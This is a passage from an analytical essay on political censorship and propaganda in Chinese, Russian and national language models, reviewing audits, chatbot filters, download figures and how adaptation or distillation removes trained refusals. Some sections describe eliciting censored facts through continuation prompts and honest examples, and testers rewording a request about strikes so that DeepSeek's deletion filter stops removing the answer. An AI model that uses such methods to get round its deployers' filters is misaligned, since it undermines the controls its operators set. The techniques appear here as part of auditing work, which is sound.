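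CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the first ones. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A Taiwanese user asking in Chinese would therefore get the party's view on about a quarter of the points, while a Mexican or Egyptian user would see little of it.

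Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

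DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. BaiChuan refused most often but was completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time.

Pan and Xu suspect that government rules cause much of the difference. The Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so Chinese training text can't be the whole explanation either. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before China's 2023 rules took effect, but it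 also came from a university, which could explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu accept that their comparison doesn't prove the cause.

Newer Chinese models still respond differently when the subject is China. *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026) gave 19 models requests involving political claims and measured how often they complied. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 55 percentage points lower for the China-critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about China-critical claims (83%) than harmless ones (70%). A benchmark that counted only refusals of dubious political requests would have rated DeepSeek as cautious, when it was refusing because of the subject. In October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers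 find* reported that Qwen did not acknowledge China's violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

China's control can also affect answers about other countries' wars. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek acknowledged international concern about Bucha only vaguely and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". In an audit by Policy Genome, DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian but repeated some Kremlin talking points in Russian. The sample is small, but a Ukrainian official has reason to worry about a Chinese model even though China has no claim on Crimea.

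### The chatbot and the download

Some of the censorship happens in filters separate from the models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes someone asking DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared on the screen, but when the chatbot began to write "Liu", for Liu Xiaobo, a filter removed the whole answer.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied these filters in five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and read the data sent between the company's servers and the browser. The filters could act on the question, the search results or the answer as the model was writing it. When asked who leads China, Qwen correctly named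 Xi Jinping. The whole answer reached the user's computer, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

The table shows the share of questions that each chatbot's filters blocked at least once.

| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
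| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The filters on DeepSeek's own chatbot were almost as strict in English as in Chinese. Switching to English makes the downloaded V3.1 repeat party narratives less often, but it would have done little for the chatbot's users. Taiwanese users had no advantage either, because the filters were about as strict in traditional characters as in simplified ones.

Downloading a model and running it elsewhere removes these filters. Hartford, who develops open models, accuses NIST of blurring the distinction between using a model through its developer's service and running a downloaded copy, which sends nothing to China. His objection to warnings about data is fair, but it doesn't undermine CAISI's findings on censorship, because CAISI ran the models on its own computers. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, also cites a study that found censorship in a locally run copy of DeepSeek-R1.

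A model's answers may still depend on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and compared its answers with those of mostly Western models. R1's answers were clearly different, but those of the R1 version hosted by Amazon were not. Neither version stood out on American political subjects. One possible explanation for the difference between the two versions is that Amazon added its own instructions or filters.

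### How far the models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other companies have built models that compete on the world market, although China watchers had expected censorship to hold Chinese models back.

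Alibaba says people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times. Fortune (2026) reports this as a six-month figure, while eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports it as a running total. A narrower count from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is about three times the combined total for Google's models (418 million) and Meta's (227 million).

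Developers also adapt Qwen more than any other model family. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Meta's Llama.

These figures don't show how many people ask Qwen about politics. Automated systems may download the same model many times. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Models that small are poor chatbots, and developers mostly use them for jobs such as sorting or searching text.

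Companies use Chinese models for work just as far from politics, where censored subjects such as Tiananmen are unlikely to come up. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation of Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb runs its own adaptation of Qwen on American infrastructure, and its assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

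The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is more worried that companies may not know which models they are using. Somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from, with each copy "carrying the original model's training and behavior." The report compares this to the network equipment of the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

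The chairs want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, to have companies list the AI components in their products, and to support American open-weight models. The last proposal is the American version of the case for a national model, and the reasons for it are mostly security and commercial dependence. Component lists would also help any government that fears foreign influence, and they would cost much less than building a model.

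### What adaptation removes

The chairs assume that an adapted copy keeps the original's behaviour. Whether it does depends on which stage of training put the censorship there.

Much of this control seems to come from post-training. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights* studies Alibaba's nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. NewsAnarchist (2026), a site that publishes AI-assisted summaries, reports that the finished model answered questions about Tiananmen Square with a stock line about its purpose as an assistant. Given the same prompts, the version from before post-training, which Alibaba also released, gave accurate accounts of Tiananmen and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

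A builder who starts from the model as it was before post-training avoids most of the trained refusals. The builder then does the post-training and decides how the model answers.

Someone who has only the finished model can often recover facts that its answers leave out or misstate. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of doing this on Chinese models, including Qwen. It used 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Xinjiang, the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward. The models refused to answer, changed the subject or stated falsehoods. Most of the methods made their answers more truthful. The most effective were having the model continue a text instead of answering a question, showing it examples of honest answers, and training it further to be honest.

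Developers have been removing this censorship for years. In June 2024, Willison (2024) relayed a tester's report that it seemed to be gone from Dolphin, community adaptations of Qwen 2. The same tester found that the original Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, but sometimes lectured the user or answered with nationalist propaganda. Counting only refusals would therefore make the Chinese answers look freer than they were.

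The most publicised attempt to remove the censorship was R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025 after retraining it on about 300 censored topics. Can Rager and other researchers at Northeastern University later found that a 70-billion-parameter version resisted their attempts to bring the censorship back. When they compressed it, as people often do to run a model on cheaper computers, it again refused in ways that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line. A government that tests the full-size model but installs a compressed copy in schools could miss the same problem.

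In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the San Francisco company CTGT trained a model this way on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asked about camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT found that the censorship had not carried over to its model when it compared answers to 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one that wasn't, and had models from four companies judge them.

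An earlier study by Naseh and colleagues, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found instead that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. Both results could be right. CTGT built its model mainly for financial reasoning, and a model that learns from DeepSeek's calculations of option prices has little chance to pick up its answers on Xinjiang. A model trained on DeepSeek's answers to all kinds of questions would have more chance to do so.

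CTGT tested only one pair of models and has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models to companies, though not ones based on Chinese models. Its result is also weak evidence about the derivatives on Hugging Face, because a model adapted from Qwen starts with Qwen's parameters, while a distilled model learns only from the original model's answers.

Slanted framing is harder to remove than refusals. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese propaganda, complains that developers who adapt Chinese models don't understand how the party "guides" information. Beijing suppresses some facts and also decides the order and wording of the rest. CEIAS cites a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. A developer who retrains a model on a list of forbidden topics wouldn't think to check its answers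 about tourism in Tibet.

Continued pretraining might weaken such a slant, since it changed Llama 2's political answers in the experiment by Waight and colleagues. But Qwen was trained on much more Chinese text than Llama 2 was, so a Taiwanese developer would need far more text to shift its answers in Chinese than a Thai developer would need to shift its answers in Thai.

### National models with Chinese parts

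In November 2025 AI Singapore, the government-backed programme behind SEA-LION, announced a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with further training on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. It also offers a version based on Google's Gemma. Using Qwen doesn't contradict Singapore's aims, because Singapore wanted better models for the region's languages and never presented SEA-LION as protection from Beijing.

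Chinese influence over a model's answers could matter more to Singapore's neighbours. Vietnam and the Philippines dispute parts of the South China Sea with China, and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI already builds on an earlier SEA-LION. CAISI's results for Kimi in Spanish and Arabic suggest that a Chinese model may repeat little of the party's line in Indonesian or Tagalog, but this would need testing. AI Singapore could ask the Qwen and Gemma versions of SEA-LION the same questions about the Spratly Islands in each of the region's languages and publish the answers.

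South Korea's dispute was about whether teams had built their models from scratch, as its national project requires. In January 2026 a rival executive accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from one made by the Chinese company Zhipu. In response, Upstage opened its training records to outside inspection, and it stayed in the project. Naver had used a Qwen component that turns images into numbers a language model can process, and the government dropped Naver that month for failing the independence requirement.

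An image component contains almost no information about Taiwan or Tiananmen, so Naver's use of one was a very weak route for propaganda. The Korean rule protects the claim to have built a Korean model. A rule meant to keep out foreign influence would focus on a model's training text and answers, and much less on who made its image component.

The risk is greater when a small developer adapts a finished chatbot model for people who care about a subject on which Beijing controls what can be said. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, which warns that Chinese models export information control, includes a case study of NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims that draws on DeepSeek's technology. NurAI's users might well ask about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

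Critics can say that using a Chinese base model defeats the purpose of a national model, because a company under Beijing's authority trained it on unpublished text that Chinese rules required the company to screen before training. Supporters answer that the builder can inspect the model and retrain it. But nobody can find an opinion on Taiwan by reading billions of parameters. In practice, inspecting a model means asking it many questions, which finds refusals easily but finds slanted framing only if somebody thought to look for it.

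Retraining is the stronger part of the reply. The Qwen 3.5 study suggests that a builder who starts from a model that has not yet been post-trained avoids the crudest censorship, and Ukraine's Siaivo applies the same principle to an American base model. A builder who starts from the finished chatbot model, or skips testing in Chinese, has a much weaker case.

Quality is the best reason to accept the risk. The House committees concede that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so a government that rules out Qwen may get a worse or more expensive model. Accepting the risk could make sense for Thailand or Malaysia, whose citizens would mostly use the model in languages where the party's influence is probably weak.

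Taiwan would have to test most thoroughly in the language where the influence is strongest. TAIDE's developers avoided this problem by starting from Llama, which was also free to download.

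## What domestic models say when tested

Starting from Llama did not keep every Taiwanese model from giving Beijing's answers. The one that Academia Sinica released in 2023 gave Beijing's date for National Day and, according to Global Voices, named Xi Jinping when asked who led "our country". The academy quickly took the model offline and said that a small team with little funding had trained it on inadequate and biased data. The team had adapted Llama 2 with text from mainland China, converted from simplified characters to the traditional ones used in Taiwan. The conversion changed only the script, so "our country" in those texts presumably still meant the People's Republic.

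Beijing's answers therefore came from text that the Taiwanese team had chosen, and nobody had to plant them. The public noticed at once because the answers were both false and unpatriotic. Even Sean Liao, a politician from the relatively Beijing-friendly Kuomintang, called this kind of risk more dangerous than TikTok.

People would be less likely to complain about a false answer that flatters their own government, so testers have to look for such answers on purpose. Supporters of a national model need evidence that it repeats neither an adversary's false claims nor its own government's. Most domestic models seem to have no published test of either.

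### The filter in TildeOpen

Latvia's TildeOpen is the most thorough attempt to keep an adversary's claims out of a domestic model's training text. Its developers blocked disinformation sites, some of them because EU law required it. The EU has banned several Russian state outlets since March 2022, and *TildeOpen LLM* counts the Pravda network among the sanctioned sites.

Lists of sites can't catch copies of state text on ordinary sites, so the developers also removed the Russian documents about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. They sorted the documents with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, so a document full of "front", "brigade" and "offensive" would go in a different group from one full of "flour" and "oven". As far as the developers know, nobody had filtered a language model's training text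 for propaganda in this way before.

They chose these subjects because Russian law makes it unsafe for one side to publish. Since 2023, that side has included people who disagree with the state about LGBT rights. *TildeOpen LLM* contrasts Russian with the other languages in the collection, whose writers can disagree in public.

But a filter based on subject ignores viewpoint. It would delete reporting by Meduza, a Russian newsroom in exile in Riga, along with the columns Meduza rebuts. It would also delete Gulag memoirs and Russian-language accounts of the Soviet deportations from Latvia, if their wording placed them in the history groups. The developers accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums.

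The lists of blocked sites also involve judgements. One comes from Latvia's media regulator, which in 2022 revoked the broadcasting licence of TV Rain, the exiled Russian channel. That decision was controversial even among firm opponents of Russia's war in Ukraine.

This loss might weaken the model where Latvia needs it. About a third of the country's residents speak Russian at home. When they ask TildeOpen in Russian about the war, it will have learned little about it in that language, so its answer will depend on how well it carries over what it learned in Latvian, English or German. Tilde's developers are counting on this transfer but did not test it.

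The paper reports no formal safety or bias evaluation and warns that the model may sometimes produce Russian propaganda. The developers explain that the usual benchmarks for bias don't exist in the Baltic languages, and that translating American ones would be pointless because Latvians have different stereotypes from Americans. That is a good reason not to use an American test of racial prejudice, but a weaker one for not asking the model whether the Bucha massacre was staged. The Estonian Language Institute's 75 questions on propaganda narratives show that a small country can write a test for propaganda.

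Measuring the filter's effect properly would mean training a second copy of TildeOpen without it and comparing the two models' answers. Training the first copy took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and the developers rule out such comparisons because they take too much computing. They could have run a smaller test instead. To find out how much the model had memorised, they gave it the first halves of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the originals. They could have done the same with articles from the blocked sites, much as DFRLab did when it gave Llama the opening sentences of RT stories. If TildeOpen had reproduced the rest of the articles, that would have shown that copies had got through the filter.

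Even a good result for TildeOpen would not show what a Latvian chatbot built on it would say. TildeOpen has not been post-trained, apart from a version its developers tuned for translation. Whoever turns it into a chatbot will choose new training examples and could repeat Academia Sinica's mistake.

### Ukrainian adaptations against their base model

Kamińska and Klynina tested Ukraine's adapted models more directly, by having models divide 100% between the recognised position and the Kremlin's. Lapa, MamayLM and the Russian-oriented Saiga are all adapted from Gemma 3, so any difference between one of them and Gemma comes from the adaptation. The researchers asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once in a form that required the model to list and rank the arguments, and once as a casual request for a short answer.

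On the more demanding form in Russian, Gemma gave the recognised position 70% on average. Saiga gave it 78% and MamayLM 77.5%, but Lapa only 50.5%. On six of the ten subjects, Lapa gave the Kremlin's position the larger share, including 70% for the claim that the United States had organised Ukraine's 2014 Euromaidan revolution as a coup.

Lapa also did poorly on the same form in Ukrainian and English, scoring on average 19 and 15 points below Saiga. It did better on Bucha, where it gave the recognised position at least 60% in every language and form.

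MamayLM's results are harder to interpret. In Russian, it scored 7.5 points above Gemma on the demanding form and 6.5 points below it on the casual one, so supporters and critics could each quote a figure in their favor.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's developers trained it mainly on literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian text with little political argument, so that in Russian it falls back on what Gemma had already learned. That can't fully explain Lapa's score, because Gemma itself scored almost 20 points higher. Something in the further training must have lowered the score, perhaps by weakening habits that Google had added in post-training, such as labelling propaganda as propaganda, but comparing finished models can't show whether that happened.

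They also suspect that Saiga did well because its Russian text included journalism and scholarship rebutting Kremlin claims, work that goes back further in Russian than in Ukrainian. If they are right, Tilde's filter removed some of the text that would best help a model resist those claims.

The percentages are an unreliable measure. On whether Ukrainians and Russians are separate peoples, Gemma listed seven arguments for separateness and six against, wrote that the case for it was much stronger, but then gave it 35%. When asked casually, it gave 75%. Repeating each question five times added little, since the researchers had set the models to always pick the most probable word. They also report that two of the four models answered the Crimea question in identical words, which is odd for models trained separately and worth checking for a mix-up.

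Ten questions on one base model are not enough to show that every adaptation would fail. But Siaivo's builders are using the same method on the same family of models, and the researchers report that Lapa, contrary to the most obvious prediction for a model adapted for Ukraine, did not reject Russian claims more firmly than its base model in any of the three languages. The developers of these models have mostly measured other things. INSAIT says that MamayLM beats models up to five times larger on Ukrainian tests and GPT-5 mini in conversation on Ukrainian subjects. It released that version in coordination with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, but made no claim about Russian narratives in its announcement.

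### Texty's 2,803 questions

In *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty and the startup OpenBabylon describe a much broader test, of 27 open-weight models. They used GPT-4o to write questions on ten subjects, from history and geopolitics to anti-corruption policy, and checked them by hand. For each of the 2,803 questions, every model had to choose one of four answers: one that was pro-Ukrainian, one that expressed what Texty calls "Western neutrality", one that followed Russian propaganda, and one that was superficial or dismissive.

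Even the best models chose the pro-Ukrainian answer only about 40% of the time. The worst three, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, did so 7–18% of the time. The most pro-Russian model picked the propaganda answer almost a third of the time. Propaganda answers were most common on history (26.9%), geopolitics (24.4%) and national identity (22.8%).

Gemma 2's low score doesn't show that adaptation helped MamayLM, because the MamayLM in this test was built from the smaller, nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and Texty's written findings don't compare the two. MamayLM is in neither the top three nor the bottom three, so its pro-Ukrainian share is between 18% and 40%. Several models not adapted for Ukraine scored higher.

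The design makes even that result hard to interpret. Texty calls its own pro-Ukrainian category "not necessarily objective". Some of the wrong answers do contradict evidence, though. For instance, most models chose the statement that eastern Ukrainians are sceptical of the EU and want closer ties with Russia, but in a February 2024 poll of government-controlled territory, 70% of people in the east supported joining the EU and only 3% preferred a customs union with Russia.

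Other answers are matters of judgement. Texty criticises a DeepSeek model for choosing the answer that economic problems and Gorbachev's policies were the main causes of the Soviet collapse and that Ukraine's independence was only a consequence. Many historians would accept the first claim and dispute the second, since Ukraine's vote for independence in December 1991 helped end the Soviet Union. A model that always picked the pro-Ukrainian answer would score 100% on this test without necessarily being accurate. The models chose the neutral answer 52.1% of the time on anti-corruption policy, where that answer may often be the right one.

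Forcing models to choose between options also doesn't show what they would say unprompted. Texty concedes that its pro-Ukrainian options sometimes use emotional wording, such as Ukraine "heroically holding on", which could push a model towards whichever option sounds more academic. On 28 questions, at least 25 of the 27 models chose the propaganda answer. Texty attributes this to all of them having learned from Russian text and Western coverage from before the full-scale invasion. But the wording of the options could also help explain why models from four countries agreed so closely.

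Finally, the questions were in English. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on twenty matched statements about the war in 112 languages, and in all three models the balance between Russian-leaning and Ukrainian-leaning answers changed with the language. INSAIT gave MamayLM its additional training in Ukrainian, so a test in English would probably miss much of the benefit.

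A fairer test would let models answer in their own words, ask the questions in Ukrainian and Russian as well, and score each answer on whether the evidence supports it rather than on which side it favors. That would take much more work, because someone would have to read thousands of open-ended answers in three languages.

### Models that nobody has tested on hostile claims

Poland has two prominent families of domestic models, Bielik and PLLuM. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that the newest Bielik scored 71.83% on a test of Polish history, customs, folklore, literature and popular culture. DeepSeek-V3, about sixty times its size, scored 71.00%. A small domestic model can evidently match a much larger foreign one on knowledge of its country, which supports the claim that local builders add something. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a six-part evaluation designed for Polish because English tests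 can introduce their own biases.

A model's knowledge of Polish folklore does not show how it would answer a Pole who asks whether Ukrainian refugees get better medical care than citizens, a common theme of Russian propaganda in Poland. No published test seems to cover how Bielik, PLLuM, Switzerland's Apertus or the European EuroLLM handle a hostile state's claims.

The lack of testing is most surprising for Taiwan's TAIDE, since the government started it partly to counter Chinese chatbots. Its developers learned from Academia Sinica's failure and used only local material from the government, newspapers, universities and publishers. Global Voices expects this to make applications more resilient to political bias, but it cites no test. In an afternoon, someone could ask TAIDE and the unmodified Llama the same hundred questions about Taiwan's status, in traditional and simplified characters,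 and publish both sets of answers.

### Alice and GigaChat

Testers have asked Russian models much more about what their own government wants people to believe. Samokhodskyi's project, Policy Genome, put seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Respublica. In Russian, Yandex's Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of seven answers, saying among other things that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Nazis run Ukraine. In Ukrainian it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. In English it refused to answer almost every question.

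The test had seven questions per language, so one different answer would have moved a score by 14 points. The gap between languages is too large to come from one answer, but the 86% score is imprecise.

Samokhodskyi calls Alice an information weapon that Yandex has programmed to hide the truth. The project's own description, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says that it does not aim to prove intent or infer causes. But the recording of Alice replacing its correct answer on Bucha partly supports Samokhodskyi's claim, because the model produced the accurate answer and a later filter removed it. The results for Saiga, an open model adapted for Russian speakers, also support it. Saiga rejected the Kremlin's claims more firmly than any other model in its test, so training on Russian text doesn't have to produce Alice's answers. Unlike people who download Saiga, Yandex has to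 satisfy the Russian state.

Alice seems to have changed over time. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Alice and VKontakte's chatbot Marusia refused to answer questions about Bucha and the status of Donetsk and Luhansk. ChatGPT did answer, and Fadeyev was surprised that its answers did not contain harsh Western propaganda, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). By January 2026 Alice was giving the Kremlin's version when it answered in Russian.

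In July 2026 Russia Matters found that Alice gave milder answers in English. It called the war a war, rejected the term "special military operation", and noted that international legal analysis describes Russia's action as aggression. It declined only the three questions about who started the war and who is to blame. The tests used different questions and languages, so they can't show a trend. But the results are consistent with the company having learned to give officials the answers they want in Russian while avoiding embarrassment abroad.

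Evidence on Sberbank's GigaChat is thinner and older. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from the West, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Across all models, 3.3% of the roughly 156,000 answers were refusals. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused much more often than that in Russian, and most often when the figure was born in Russia. Many of their refusals were the same stock message, which suggests that a filter produced them. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT suggested a web search.

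These models were from 2024, and refusing to describe a politician is different from lying about one. Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, such as when a model left out a war crime that at least 80% of the models mentioned. YandexGPT left out more than most models, but so did Claude, perhaps because both write short answers. Most of the models used to set this standard were Western, so a Russian or Chinese model could fail by disagreeing with them.

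Russian filters can be crude enough to block even the government's own version of events. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared Kandinsky, a Russian image generator, with the American Midjourney. Midjourney generated every image requested, including a fictional NATO occupation of Ukraine. Kandinsky blocked 49% of the requests, including all that contained the word "Ukraine". It also blocked some that described Russia "liberating" Ukrainian cities, the Kremlin's term for conquering them. The filter's developers apparently preferred to block a request rather than risk an image that contradicted the official line.

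### Knowledge that a domestic model hides

A domestic model can contain more information about its country than foreign models do and still give its users less. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a November 2025 experiment that found this in DeepSeek. The experiment compared the answers of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini on five situations that Chinese workers face, including illegal overtime at technology companies in Hangzhou, a protest by delivery drivers, and the Jasic case of 2018, in which the authorities arrested workers in Shenzhen who had tried to form an independent union.

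When asked directly how to strike, DeepSeek began to answer, then deleted the text and suggested changing the subject. The testers took screenshots of answers before they disappeared and used them to work out which words had triggered the deletion. When they asked about "collective pressure actions" instead, DeepSeek gave detailed advice. It suggested sounding out colleagues, agreeing on demands, and choosing representatives whom everyone would support by taking sick leave at the same time if managers retaliated. When asked about overtime, it also gave the addresses and phone numbers of local labour offices.

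ChatGPT answered freely but had less information. It recommended that workers contact Yirenping, an organisation that shut down years ago, and China Labor Watch, which works from abroad. Gazzetta warns that trying to reach such groups could draw police attention to a worker. Gemini explained clearly why the state had suppressed the Jasic workers, but kept telling people to consult a lawyer.

The test covered only five situations and didn't score the answers, so it is closer to reporting than to measurement. DeepSeek also sometimes answered the same question differently on a second attempt. Still, the results separate local knowledge from national control, which supporters of national models tend to treat as one thing. DeepSeek's usefulness most likely came from Chinese text about Chinese workplaces, while the deletions came from Chinese control. A government that wants models to have local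 knowledge doesn't need to control them, since it could publish its archives and leave the filters to someone else.

Gazzetta's summary of the result, that freedom from censorship "hasn't equaled real-world understanding", needs the same caution. It fairly describes ChatGPT's advice on strikes, but not the answers about the war in Ukraine in Policy Genome's test. There the Western models were 86–95% accurate, while Alice gave wrong answers in Russian despite its local knowledge.

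### Comparing models by home country

If models generally favoured the country where they were made, a national model would be suspect wherever it came from. *Do language models favor their home countries?* tested this by having GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and France's Mistral rate six world leaders on a five-point scale for their handling of the economy, foreign relations, human rights and the environment. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three did, especially in simplified Chinese. Mistral did not favour Emmanuel Macron. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although Elon Musk had been criticising him.

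The home bias appeared in DeepSeek, the model from the authoritarian state, but it was limited. DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi, rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and rated Taiwan and Japan highest of all the places it was asked about.

A favourable rating isn't false in itself, but when the researchers raised GPT's and DeepSeek's opinion of a leader, the models became more likely to agree with false stories that glorified that leader. Their agreement with false attacks changed less, probably because the companies train their models to avoid abusive content. A test that covers only a hostile state's smears would therefore miss the flattering falsehoods that a domestic model is most likely to tell.

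In Texty's tests, a model's country of origin predicted little about how often it chose the pro-Ukrainian answer. Canadian models chose it 30.8% of the time on average, French models 26.7%, American models 25.4% and Chinese models 22.1%, a spread of about nine points. Microsoft alone made two of the best models and one of the worst, which scored about twenty points or more below the other two.

American models also refuse some political requests. In the test by Noels and colleagues, Gemini with its normal safety filters refused most often when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries. By contrast, the ten commercial models that Meta's Oversight Board asked for political criticism refused more often when the request concerned countries with restrictive speech laws. Fortune (2026) reports that they refused 34% of requests about five such countries, including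 Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five freer ones, including Taiwan. A fair assessment of a national model would compare it with these figures, since nobody has built a perfectly frank model.

Noels and colleagues recommend developing more regionally and ideologically diverse models, including through investment in domestic AI, so that people can see where answers differ. This only helps people who can use several models. A Russian who can only use Alice, for example, cannot compare its answers with Claude's.

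### Asking democracies about their own disputed acts

People have asked Russian and Chinese models many questions about what the Russian and Chinese governments did, but hardly anybody has asked a Ukrainian, Taiwanese or Latvian model about its own government's actions.

| Model | Tested on a hostile state's claims? | Tested on its own government's disputed acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa (Ukraine) | Yes, by Kamińska and Klynina; weakest of four | No known test |
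| MamayLM (made in Bulgaria for Ukraine) | Yes, by Kamińska and Klynina, with mixed results, and by Texty | No known test |
| Lapathoniia (Ukraine) | Slightly, in Russia Matters' nine questions | Slightly, in the same questions |
| TildeOpen (Latvia) | No, as its developers acknowledge | No known test |
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | No known test | No known test |
| Alice (Russia) | Not in these tests | Yes, by Samokhodskyi and Russia Matters |
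| GigaChat (Russia) | Not in these tests | Partly, through refusals about Russian-born politicians |

The closest thing to an exception is Russia Matters' question about who was winning the war in July 2026. Claude, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alice all said it was a stalemate. Lapathoniia, the Ukrainian chatbot, answered that Russia had the advantage, and attributed this to limited access to Starlink terminals and a shortage of Ukrainian soldiers. It also called a full reconquest of Donbas and Crimea practically impossible. The researchers found this remarkable for a chatbot from a country at war.

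The answer is good evidence that nobody had trained Lapathoniia to favour Ukraine, but it may well have been wrong. Claude and Alice both put Russia's gains at about 15 square miles in four weeks, and Alice cited an estimate that Ukraine had gained slightly more. Three questions later, Lapathoniia described the front as a stalemate. Rewarding a model for criticising its own side is the same kind of mistake as rewarding it for loyalty, and the only sound way to audit a model is to check each answer against the evidence.

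Good questions for testing whether a model favours its own government are ones on which a democratic government has an official position and independent historians or courts have documented something less comfortable. The 1943 killings in Volhynia are an unusually clear example because they divide Poland and Ukraine, which are not adversaries. Ukrainian nationalist insurgents killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians there. Poland's parliament calls this genocide, and Ukraine rejects the word. Testers could ask the Polish model Bielik and the Ukrainian model Lapa about Volhynia in both languages and check whether each model's answers favour its own government's position.

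Latvia's case is more awkward. Every March some Latvians commemorate the Latvian Legion, which fought as part of the Waffen-SS and included many conscripts. Russian media use the event to portray Latvia as a country that honours Nazis. An accurate model has to give the facts that suit the Kremlin's story and explain what the story leaves out, without avoiding the subject. Tilde removed Russian text on history and war, so anyone building a Latvian chatbot on TildeOpen should first check how it handles this subject.

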